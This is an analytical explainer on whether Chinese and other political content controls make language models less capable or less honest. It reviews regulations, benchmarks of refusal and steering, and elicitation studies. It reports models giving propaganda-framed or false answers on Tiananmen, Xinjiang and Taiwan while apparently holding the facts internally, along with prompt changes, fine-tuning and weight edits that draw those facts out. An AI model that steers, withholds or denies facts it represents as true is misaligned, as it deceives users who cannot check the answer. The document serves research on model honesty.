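# Do political content controls make language models less capable or less honest?

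## What are political content controls, and what would count as a cost?

A political content control is any measure that makes a language model avoid, reframe or deny political content because an authority or an owner requires it. A language model is the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. China has published unusually detailed rules for such controls, and most of the evidence about their effects comes from Chinese models, though there are also cases in Russia and the United States. Chinese controls usually concern the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the status of Taiwan, the treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs, and criticism of Communist Party leaders.

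Whether these controls damage a model depends on the stage of its development at which they are added and on what counts as damage. This is a separate question from whether the controls are objectionable.

### Where a control can act

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, books and computer code. Training software feeds it a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) to make the right word slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the parameters encode grammar, many facts, and much of the model's skill at reasoning and coding. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters again by training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding some answers over others.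 This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant and determines which questions it answers and in what tone. Once the company deploys the model, the parameters stay fixed. Ordinary software passes users' questions to the model and returns its answers, often adding the results of a web search.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse AI safety techniques, describes three layers of control. Developers can delete documents from the training corpus if they match a keyword or a trained classifier flags them. The model cannot later provide information missing from the corpus unless someone supplies it in fine-tuning or in the user's prompt. In fine-tuning, developers can supply examples in which the correct reply to a question about 1989 is a refusal or the official account. In the live service, a filter can block the question, erase the answer, or remove certain pages from the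 search results before the model reads them.

Only corpus filtering and fine-tuning can change the model itself, because only they affect its parameters. A filter in the live service may withhold a good answer, and doctored search results may lead to a bad one, but neither makes the model worse at algebra or more inclined to deceive. Any harm the filter does is limited to the conversations in which it activates.

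DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how the layers combine. Fortune (2025) described the company's app generating paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then abruptly replacing them with a stock message. The model therefore had information about the subject, and fine-tuning had not fully suppressed it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek's filter that Chinese regulation acts on infrastructure, whereas Western companies constrain their models in training.

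That contrast goes too far, because some of R1's censorship seems to be in the weights and some in the software around them, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that a user who ran DeepSeek locally, out of reach of the company's servers, still got propaganda lines. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's behaviour on political questions persists across languages and also appears in distilled models, which developers trained on R1's outputs. A filter on a server could not cause this. The distilled models inherit the censorship only partly, since Fortune found it far less consistent in the small ones.

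Researchers can study R1 in this way because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anybody can download, run and alter its parameters. When a closed model refuses a question, an outsider cannot tell which layer produced the refusal. Even within one model family, results can depend on how the models are accessed. In tests reported by *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3-8B censored 74% of adversarial questions about the Chinese Communist Party, while several Qwen models accessed through an online interface returned too many errors to score, probably because of an extra filter. Open weights also allow a model's controls to spread to other countries. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies building on DeepSeek can pass its restrictions on to users without anyone noticing.

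### What the Chinese rules require

The basic legal text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Providers must also improve the accuracy of their services' output (Article 4) and the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data (Article 7). The Measures contain no rule for when an accurate statement harms the nation's image.

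Article 17 of the Measures requires services that can shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it, and correct the fault by measures such as further training of the model. Content that a filter catches can therefore lead to later changes in the model's parameters. The Measures do not cover models that a company or university develops but does not offer to the mainland public.

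The numbers come from technical standards. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. A draft national standard followed in May, and the final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values and closely follow Article 4, nine are kinds of discrimination, and the other fourteen cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable advice in fields like medicine. The list names no forbidden events, so developers have to turn phrases like "harming the national image" into keywords and test questions themselves.

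| What the provider checks | How | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | Reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| The filtered corpus, by hand | At least 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% must pass |
| The filtered corpus, by keyword or classifier | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% must pass |
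| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuse at most 5% |

The 5% rule can exclude a lot of acceptable material, because a "source" can be an entire web domain or open dataset. If 6% of the material on a site fails, the other 94% is excluded too. The pass rates for the finished corpus still allow a lot of failing material. A corpus of a billion documents could meet the 98% test with twenty million failing documents in it, so a model could still learn about June 1989 from a compliant corpus. The corpus limits also count pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement, so they do not measure political filtering alone. Experiments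 are needed to determine how such filtering affects a model.

The 90% test applies to "model-generated content", which a note in the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. On a plain reading, then, a provider cannot pass by adding a good filter to an unaltered model. The standard suggests changing the model by optimising it against the question bank and fine-tuning it on answers that annotators have labelled for safety.

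The regulator also counts over-refusal as a cost. Under the standard, the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered." The bank of questions it must not refuse has to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, subjects that a nervous developer would rather have the model avoid. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

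Together, though, these limits encourage steering, which means answering in the approved framing by omission, slant or false statement. A model has to answer ordinary questions about Chinese history without harming the national image, and steering is the easiest way to do both. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports a shift from refusal to steering in newer Qwen models. The standard gives developers one reason to make that shift, but there are others, including that users dislike refusals.

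It is hard to judge from outside how strictly these rules are applied. The standard is only a recommended one. Working from the 2024 draft, Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that it has no legal force of its own and that developers run its tests themselves. The authorities then run their own tests before a release. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, told developers that provincial regulators often expect a refusal rate of 97% rather than the standard's 95%, and 5,000 to 10,000 test questions rather than 2,000. But Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies can use non-compliant data and hide it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates these documents, doubts how closely firms will follow them while racing to release new models.

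According to Bit Wise, Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, published an article in April 2024 asking for lighter control of training data, to leave room for technical progress, and offering tighter restrictions on outputs in exchange. Alibaba is an interested party, but its request suggests that a leading developer expected the rules to hold back progress mainly by restricting training data.

If anything, regulators have since moved the other way. Rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, require the training data itself to comply with socialist core values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The 2023 Measures, which remain in force, apply that phrase to the service. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the internet regulator said the operators of four major chatbots (Qwen, Doubao,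 Yuanbao and Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of both training and output content. The declared targets of the regulator's campaign were fabricated news, impersonation, vulgar material and harm to minors, so it is weak evidence of tighter political control.

### Capability, accuracy and honesty

People who call a censored model "worse" may mean different things. Suppose a user asks three models what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989.

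The developers of model A removed every account of the killings from its corpus, so it has lost some capability, in the narrow sense of factual recall. If it replies that it does not know, the reply is honest and accurate. If it repeats an official version, the only one in its corpus, the reply is inaccurate but not dishonest, because the model learned nothing that contradicts it.

Model B learned about the killings but replies that it cannot discuss them. Its capability is intact, and the reply is true, though incomplete. If it instead replied "I have no information about that," it would be making a false statement about itself. A test that only counts refusals would score both replies the same.

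Model C learned about the killings and represents them internally as fact, but answers that they did not happen. It has lost no capability. Its answer is inaccurate because it is false, and dishonest because it conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. Here, "represents" means only that the truth of the statement leaves a trace in the model's internal activity that researchers can detect. The model need not hold beliefs as a person does.

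A and C can produce the same false sentence. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the answer itself, either from the model's internals or from what it says under different conditions. Most classifications of censorship are based only on the output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* follows Xu and colleagues in separating "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive reply. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* sorts replies into refusing, steering and answering factually. This second scheme is more useful, since a reply can mislead by selecting facts without stating anything false, but neither scheme can show dishonesty by itself.

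The Chinese standard uses "accuracy" in yet another sense. It requires providers to bring a model's answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The difference between this and factual accuracy hardly matters in chemistry. But when the state has censored a subject for decades, the censorship has partly shaped mainstream perception, so an answer can meet the standard for accuracy and still be false.

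### Cost as a difference

A control has a cost if the model would have done better without it. For any measure of performance,

cost of the control = score of the model without the control − score of the same model with it.

Measuring the cost of political controls requires comparing the same model with and without them. If a Chinese model scores below an American one in mathematics, the gap may come from its size, chips, data or engineers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship. If a controlled model ranks near the top, the controls did not prevent that ranking, but the model might have scored higher without them.

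Ideally, researchers would compare two versions of one model that differ mainly in the political control, but outsiders seldom get such a pair. Pre-training is expensive, and a developer has little reason to pay for it twice just to measure the effects of censorship. So if the developer filters the corpus before training, as the standard requires, no unfiltered version exists. If the control is added by fine-tuning, an earlier version does exist, but it also lacks the other training that made the model a useful assistant, so it differs in far more than politics. Chinese law probably doesn't prevent developers from making an uncontrolled version for comparison, since the Measures exempt models that never reach the public.

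Even if a developer dropped every filter, the model would not be a baseline free of state influence, because part of that influence is already in the training corpus. *Position* points out that Western models also self-censor when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

Researchers therefore work with substitutes. In an early attempt from 2024, Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* put the same political questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, an international platform for open models, and on their officially approved Chinese services. Asked whether China has the rule of law, Qwen gave a composed answer on Hugging Face. On the Chinese platform it followed the official narrative but lapsed into nonsense, with phrases such as "the rule of Frosty". This looks like a cost in quality, but it is a single answer,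 and the two versions may have differed in other ways. The comparison also reveals only controls added on the Chinese service, not those already in the model's weights. DeepSeek gave pro-government answers on both platforms, as one would expect if the control was in its weights. Yu concluded that the Chinese developers had so far kept quality high despite the restrictions.

Another approach starts from a controlled open-weight model and removes the control by further training or by editing the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes edited versions of R1 that answer sensitive questions and largely keep their benchmark scores. This gives a real pair of models to compare, but removing the control can also damage or improve the model in ways unrelated to politics. Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the topic, as *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*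 does by pairing questions about China with structurally identical ones about the West. Every model scored as neutral on the Western questions. Such a test isolates steering well but cannot detect a general loss of ability, which would lower scores on both sets of questions equally.

Political content controls could have four costs, each of which has to be measured separately. A control may make answers on the controlled topics less truthful. It may reduce general capability in areas such as mathematics, coding and unrelated factual recall; researchers call capability lost to training that constrains a model's behaviour an alignment tax. It may spoil ordinary work that merely mentions a controlled topic, such as a translation or a piece of software. Finally, training a model to deny certain facts may make it less honest about everything else. A filter in the live service can cause only the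 first and third costs, while corpus filtering and fine-tuning could in principle cause all four. One cost can occur without the others; for example, a model can deny a massacre without getting worse at algebra.

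## How truthful are controlled models on the controlled topics?

Untruthful answers on the controlled topics are the easiest of the four possible harms to find, since anyone can ask a Chinese model about June 1989. Measuring this harm is harder, because the result depends on which questions researchers ask, what they count as a bad answer, and how often models without the controls fail on the same questions.

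### Refusals and wrong answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from three collections of suppressed material: events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five were American. Pan and Xu asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

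A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". It counted as "completely inaccurate" if it missed the key components of the correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. The last column shows the share of inaccurate answers among the questions the model did not refuse, assuming no reply counts as both.

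| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate, as a share of questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | about 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | about 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6% | 6% |

The gap in refusals is large and hard to dispute, but the gap in accuracy is less consistent across models. BaiChuan matches GPT-4o in the third column mainly because it often refused to answer, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. ChatGLM did no worse than GPT-4. In the regression in Pan and Xu's supplement, neither BaiChuan nor ChatGLM was less accurate than GPT-3.5 by more than chance could explain. Pan and Xu's general finding that Chinese models are less accurate therefore depends on Ernie Bot and DeepSeek.

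Answer length is weaker evidence. BaiChuan's replies averaged 172 characters and GPT-4o's more than 960, but refusals are short and lower the average. When Pan and Xu excluded refusals, DeepSeek's and ChatGLM's answers were at least as long as GPT-4's, and much of the remaining gap between the two groups came from GPT-4o, which gives long answers on every topic.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one. Others left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall and described managing the internet "in accordance with the law". The rest were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That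 may not be deliberate censorship, since models often make things up about people who barely appear in their training data. Three Chinese chatbots tested for Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave no information about Liu.

Chinese models might do badly on these questions for reasons unrelated to political control, such as weaker engineering or different customers. A generally weak model would also do badly on less sensitive questions. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions, out of the 145, that they considered less sensitive, including ones about Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers to them were over 40% longer than its average across all 145 questions, while GPT-4o's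 were less than 15% longer.

This test cannot fully separate the effects of controls on the models from those of decades of web censorship. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it, so Chinese models could also learn from more text on the milder topics. Their comparison of languages helps a little. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If gaps in Chinese-language text fully explained the difference between Chinese and American models, asking in English should have reduced it more.

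Pan and Xu say their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the other three Chinese models. This suggests that regulation may have contributed, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which might explain the difference equally well.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

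DeepSeek's R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the company's developer interface returns both texts. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used both to audit R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. For comparison, they also asked it to comment on 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

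R1 returned an error or a blank for only 12 of the 646 topics. In another 72 cases, or 11%, the reasoning mentioned keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. The answers that abandoned the subject mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. R1 censored questions about the legal system, politics and history the most. It censored none about the environment and technology, even though censors had removed articles on those subjects too.

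The keyword measure is crude. It passes an answer that repeats the word "Xinjiang" while praising government policy there, so the 11% counts only replies that seemed to drop the subject. The measure could also wrongly flag an answer that paraphrases the topic.

Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler changes by giving R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treating V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers used words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" less often than V3's replies did, and used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, more often. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that receives a page of someone's reasoning may well review it instead of answering the question, and some of the words missing from R1's answers ("comment", "suggestion", "improve") look like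 the vocabulary of a review. V3 is also a Chinese model with its own controls, so it is a poor stand-in for an uncensored one.

Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused 36% of the time, while Qiu and colleagues report 2%. Much of the gap probably comes from how they define a refusal. Pan and Xu count a brief apology, whereas Qiu and colleagues count only an error or an empty reply. In their audit, an apology that drops the topic would instead be among the 72 off-topic answers. The questions also differed, since many of Pan and Xu's named a particular dissident or protest, while Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on social issues. A refusal rate therefore means little without knowing which questions were asked and how refusals were counted.

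### From refusal to steering

Chinese censors shape public narratives as well as delete content. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes this policy, called "public opinion guidance", which dates from the aftermath of the 1989 massacre and which China has since extended to AI. In a chatbot, this guidance takes the form of steering.

Greg Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* provides the clearest measurements of a shift towards steering. Frank put 16 Chinese-language questions on eight sensitive topics to small open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen family. He counted the refusals and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the remaining answers from 1 (a neutral account giving established facts) to 5 (party talking points that deny those facts).

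| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then fell, but the steering score increased with each generation until it reached the top of the scale. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers were short stock replies that could be counted as refusals. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had removed the censorship. They would also rank Qwen3.5 above GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, even though a user would learn far more from GLM, which refused three of the 16 questions but averaged 1.08 for steering on the rest.

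Finer categories do not necessarily solve the problem. SpeechMap, a project that tests what models are willing to discuss, asked Chinese models 50 questions about China in English, Chinese and Finnish. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) explains that a judge model labelled each reply complete, evasive or a denial. A reply counted as complete if it contained enough information to answer the question, so one that fluently repeated the official account could qualify.

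People as well as a judge model read some of the Chinese-language replies Frank collected. In the human review, 94% of 32 replies from Qwen2.5-7B used party framing and 3% were accurate. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 used party framing in 78% of its replies and gave no accurate ones, and about a third of its replies also got facts wrong. GLM-4-9B was accurate 88% of the time and never used party framing. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank included as a Western comparison, was accurate in only 34% of its replies and evaded the question in 59%. So a small model can do badly in Chinese without any Chinese controls, though Phi-4-mini failed mostly by evading.

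Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) suggests how a developer might produce steering. Qwen's output listed instructions to "focus on China's achievements" and avoid negative statements about the country, but stated that it would be "neutral and objective" about other countries. A model's report of its own instructions may be partly invented, but Qwen's fits the pattern in Frank's data.

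Steering does more harm than refusal to a user who knows little about the subject. A user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident official account would need the very knowledge they were asking for to recognise the steering.

### The models of late 2026

Newer tests show that Chinese models differ considerably from one another. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked at least 25 of them hundreds of free-response questions about China in five languages. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov 2026) reports the results on a scale of "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max were the most pro-China, and Grok 4.7 was the least. In between, the ranking does not strictly follow national origin. The Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks among the American and European models, and South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranks next to several Chinese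 ones. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

Most of the recent Chinese models in these tests rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead, as Frank's Qwen results would suggest. The exception is DeepSeek, whose latest model refused many of the political questions. The German company Aleph Alpha found the same in a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions, published on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of them. So the move from refusal to steering is a trend at Alibaba and some other developers, not across the whole industry.

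Aleph Alpha's grading system rated only 17% to 41% of the answers from six Chinese models as balanced. The other answers repeated the official line, deflected or refused. Claude Sonnet 5, an American model, scored 70%, and Mistral Small, a French one, scored 92%. These scores, rather than 100%, are a rough baseline for the Chinese models. They differ enough to make the size of the gap uncertain, but it is large even against the lower score. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that might otherwise use Chinese models, so it gains if those models look bad. It has published its method and sample answers, so others can check its work.

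On the same benchmark, Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, gave the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. That would be a big effect from 0.04% of the examples, and the only way to confirm it would be to train a version of the model without them.

Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. The shift in the American models probably comes from the Chinese state's influence on Chinese-language text, which must also explain some of the shift in the Chinese models.

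For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models available in Europe about the camps in Xinjiang. Mistral Medium answered "no" or denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 replies in Chinese. It never did so in French or English, though he collected only ten replies in those languages. American models denied the camps in 2 of 138 replies. A false answer in Chinese is therefore not enough to show that a developer added a political control.

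Telling a model where it is being used also changes its answers. Ozerov told models in the prompt that a company in a given country was using them internally. Answers generally became less favourable to China when the country was the United States, and some models' answers became more favourable when it was mainland China.

Refusals and endorsements of official positions also typically became less frequent when Ozerov ran Chinese models as agents, inside software that lets a model carry out coding tasks step by step. The reason is unclear, but the agent software, like the statement about a company, may make the conversation look less like one with a member of the Chinese public. A score from an ordinary chat may therefore overstate the slant that a programmer encounters when using the same model in such software.

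### Who decides what is true?

One objection to all of these tests is that most of the people deciding the right answers are Western critics of the Chinese government, and some have a stake in the result. The think tank CEPA, for example, cites an assessment of DeepSeek by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which is not a neutral body. *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf* (任, 2026), published on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, attributes Western criticism of Chinese AI to geopolitical and commercial interests. The article is about complaints over copyright, privacy and security, but its argument applies just as easily to political tests.

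The objection is serious for normative questions, which ask what is good or what ought to happen. Ozerov's measure of pro-China lean counts agreement with official narratives, but it also counts any answer that sides with government authority or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A model can do those things without saying anything false, so a lean of +0.5 doesn't measure how often its answers are untrue.

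Which government runs Taiwan is a matter of fact, but whether Taiwan ought to count as a sovereign state is partly a matter of law and politics. In early 2026, a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty tested 17 models with the same questions in Chinese and English. Fifteen gave measurably different answers in the two languages, and only GPT-4o Mini scored ten out of ten in both. The scores probably reflect agreement with the benchmark's position as well as factual accuracy. Image generators raise the same difficulty. Ozerov found that several, including OpenAI's newest image model, produced official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

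The objection is much weaker for plain factual questions. No government claims that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese nuclear scientist. Many of Pan and Xu's criteria are similarly basic, such as identifying a novel and its author. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran a more contentious test. It collected ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media and asked five Chinese models about them. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. NewsGuard decided which claims were false, but readers can check each of the ten themselves, which they can't do with a general score for balance. The 60% includes failures to correct a claim, so it is not a rate of false statements.

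Inconsistent answers can reveal a falsehood even without an outside source to check them against. If a model says in French that there are camps in Xinjiang and denies it in Chinese, at least one of the answers is false, whichever government is right. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's English questions with detailed historical accounts, but in Chinese it refused to answer on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The English answers show that the model was able to answer, although refusing in Chinese doesn't contradict them.

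### Matched questions, judges and small samples

Frank's matched questions paired Tiananmen Square with Kent State, the American university where National Guardsmen shot students in 1970, and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. These pairs control for general caution, because a model that refuses to discuss any killing of protesters by soldiers will refuse both the Tiananmen and Kent State questions, and the difference between them will be zero.

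The Western questions are less useful for measuring steering, because the scale runs from neutral history to Chinese Communist Party talking points, and the party has few talking points about Kent State. An answer that whitewashed the shootings on behalf of the American authorities might also have scored a neutral 1. The events also differ in how openly people have discussed them. Americans have written freely about Kent State for decades, so models have far more frank material to learn from.

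The wording of the China questions matters too. All 16 in Chinese were accusatory or provocative, and a model might push back against a loaded question even if it has no political controls. Phi-4-mini, for example, refused provocative questions but not neutral ones. But Frank found that some Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square.

The reliability of the judge models is also a concern. Frank took 96 replies from models whose internals he had edited and had both people and judge models sort them into eight categories. On a coarse division into made-up answers, refusals and everything else, the judges agreed with the human reviewer 87% to 90% of the time. On the eight categories, agreement fell to between 54% and 57%. Most of the disagreement was over political evasion. Gemini put 43 replies in that category, and the human reviewer agreed on only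 14. The reviewer considered most of the other 29 incomplete, too generic or even accurate. Human reviewers also disagreed with one another about evasion in the Chinese-language replies, though much less about party framing. Edited models probably give more muddled replies than ordinary ones, so the error rate may be lower for unedited models. Still, Gemini also produced the steering scores, and its tendency to label vague answers as political evasion would inflate them.

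Pan and Xu's automated measures did better, reaching over 90% agreement with human and model evaluations on refusals and 83% agreement with human reviewers on accuracy. That is enough to establish a 36-point gap in refusals, but not a two-point gap in accuracy.

How researchers score refusals can also change a ranking. *Model Audit*, a companion site to research on state media and language models, describes a test in which a judge model picks the more favourable of two answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. A refusal usually lost to a substantive answer, so the test treated a reply with no opinion as an unfavourable one. Ozerov lets readers choose whether to count a refusal as neutral, count it as pro-China or leave it out, which matters a great deal for a model like DeepSeek's.

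The results of Frank's survey of 46 models depended heavily on sample size. He measured how much more often each model censored questions about China than their Western counterparts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points with eight pairs of questions, but only 9 with 32 pairs. With the same change, one version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 points to −3, and Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 (apparently censoring the Western questions more) to +74. With only eight pairs, a single changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

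In the larger test, 29 of the 38 models with usable results showed little or no difference, including all the leading Western ones. Only four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible for its gap. These figures apply to the models as he accessed them, in English through an online service, and do not rule out steering in Chinese.

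By that standard, 16 questions is a small sample for inferring a trend in the Qwen family. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5 were equally likely to refuse, a split as uneven as four refusals to none would still occur about one time in ten. No human checked the perfect steering scores, either. The trend is more credible because Ozerov, using hundreds of questions and newer models, also found that most recent Chinese models endorse official positions more than they refuse.

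## Do the models know the facts they withhold or deny?

A false answer about June 1989 is dishonest if the model has the facts and ignorant if it doesn't. The difference also affects how to correct the model. If the facts are missing, they have to be supplied through more training or a web search. Otherwise, the model only has to stop withholding them.

Here, a model "knows" a fact if the information is in its parameters and can affect what it writes. Researchers test for this by asking a question many times to see if a correct answer ever appears, or by asking it in another language. They can also show a model one of its own false answers and ask whether it is accurate, or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth or falsehood from the model's internal activity. Any of these methods can mislead. One correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a probe may pick up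 something that only tends to accompany falsehood, such as an official tone.

GLM-Z1 clearly knew about Tiananmen, since it refused to discuss it in Chinese but not in other languages. For most other models, the evidence comes from repeated questioning and probes.

### Drawing out the facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test. The team had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers for accuracy. The team kept the 100 questions whose answers had the lowest ratings, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the tests.

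Because of this selection, the results overstate how often Qwen3 goes wrong on Chinese politics in general. The rating scale also scored false answers 0 and refusals 50, which favoured questions the model answers falsely over those it always refuses. The team wanted questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes correctly, since the correct answers suggest that it has the information.

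Casademunt and colleagues collected more than 1,500 reference facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an American model without these controls. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember June 1989, the facts include candles and the Goddess of Democracy. Gemini then compared the tested models' answers with these facts and scored each answer from 0 to 100. What they call an honesty score measures accuracy and completeness, so ignorance can lower it as much as dishonesty.

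The team fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. In some examples, the instructions encouraged the assistant to deceive, but it answered honestly. In others, it admitted that its previous reply was deceptive. Three other models were too big to fine-tune, so the team changed only the text before the question.

| Model | Version | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting at least one fact |
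|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 55.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty fine-tuning | 40.2 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Changed prompt | 76.9 | 74.4% | 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Original | 26.9 | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Changed prompt | 74.6 | 61.8% | 17.7% |
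| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 27.1 | 25.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Changed prompt | 50.5 | 45.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reference | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% |

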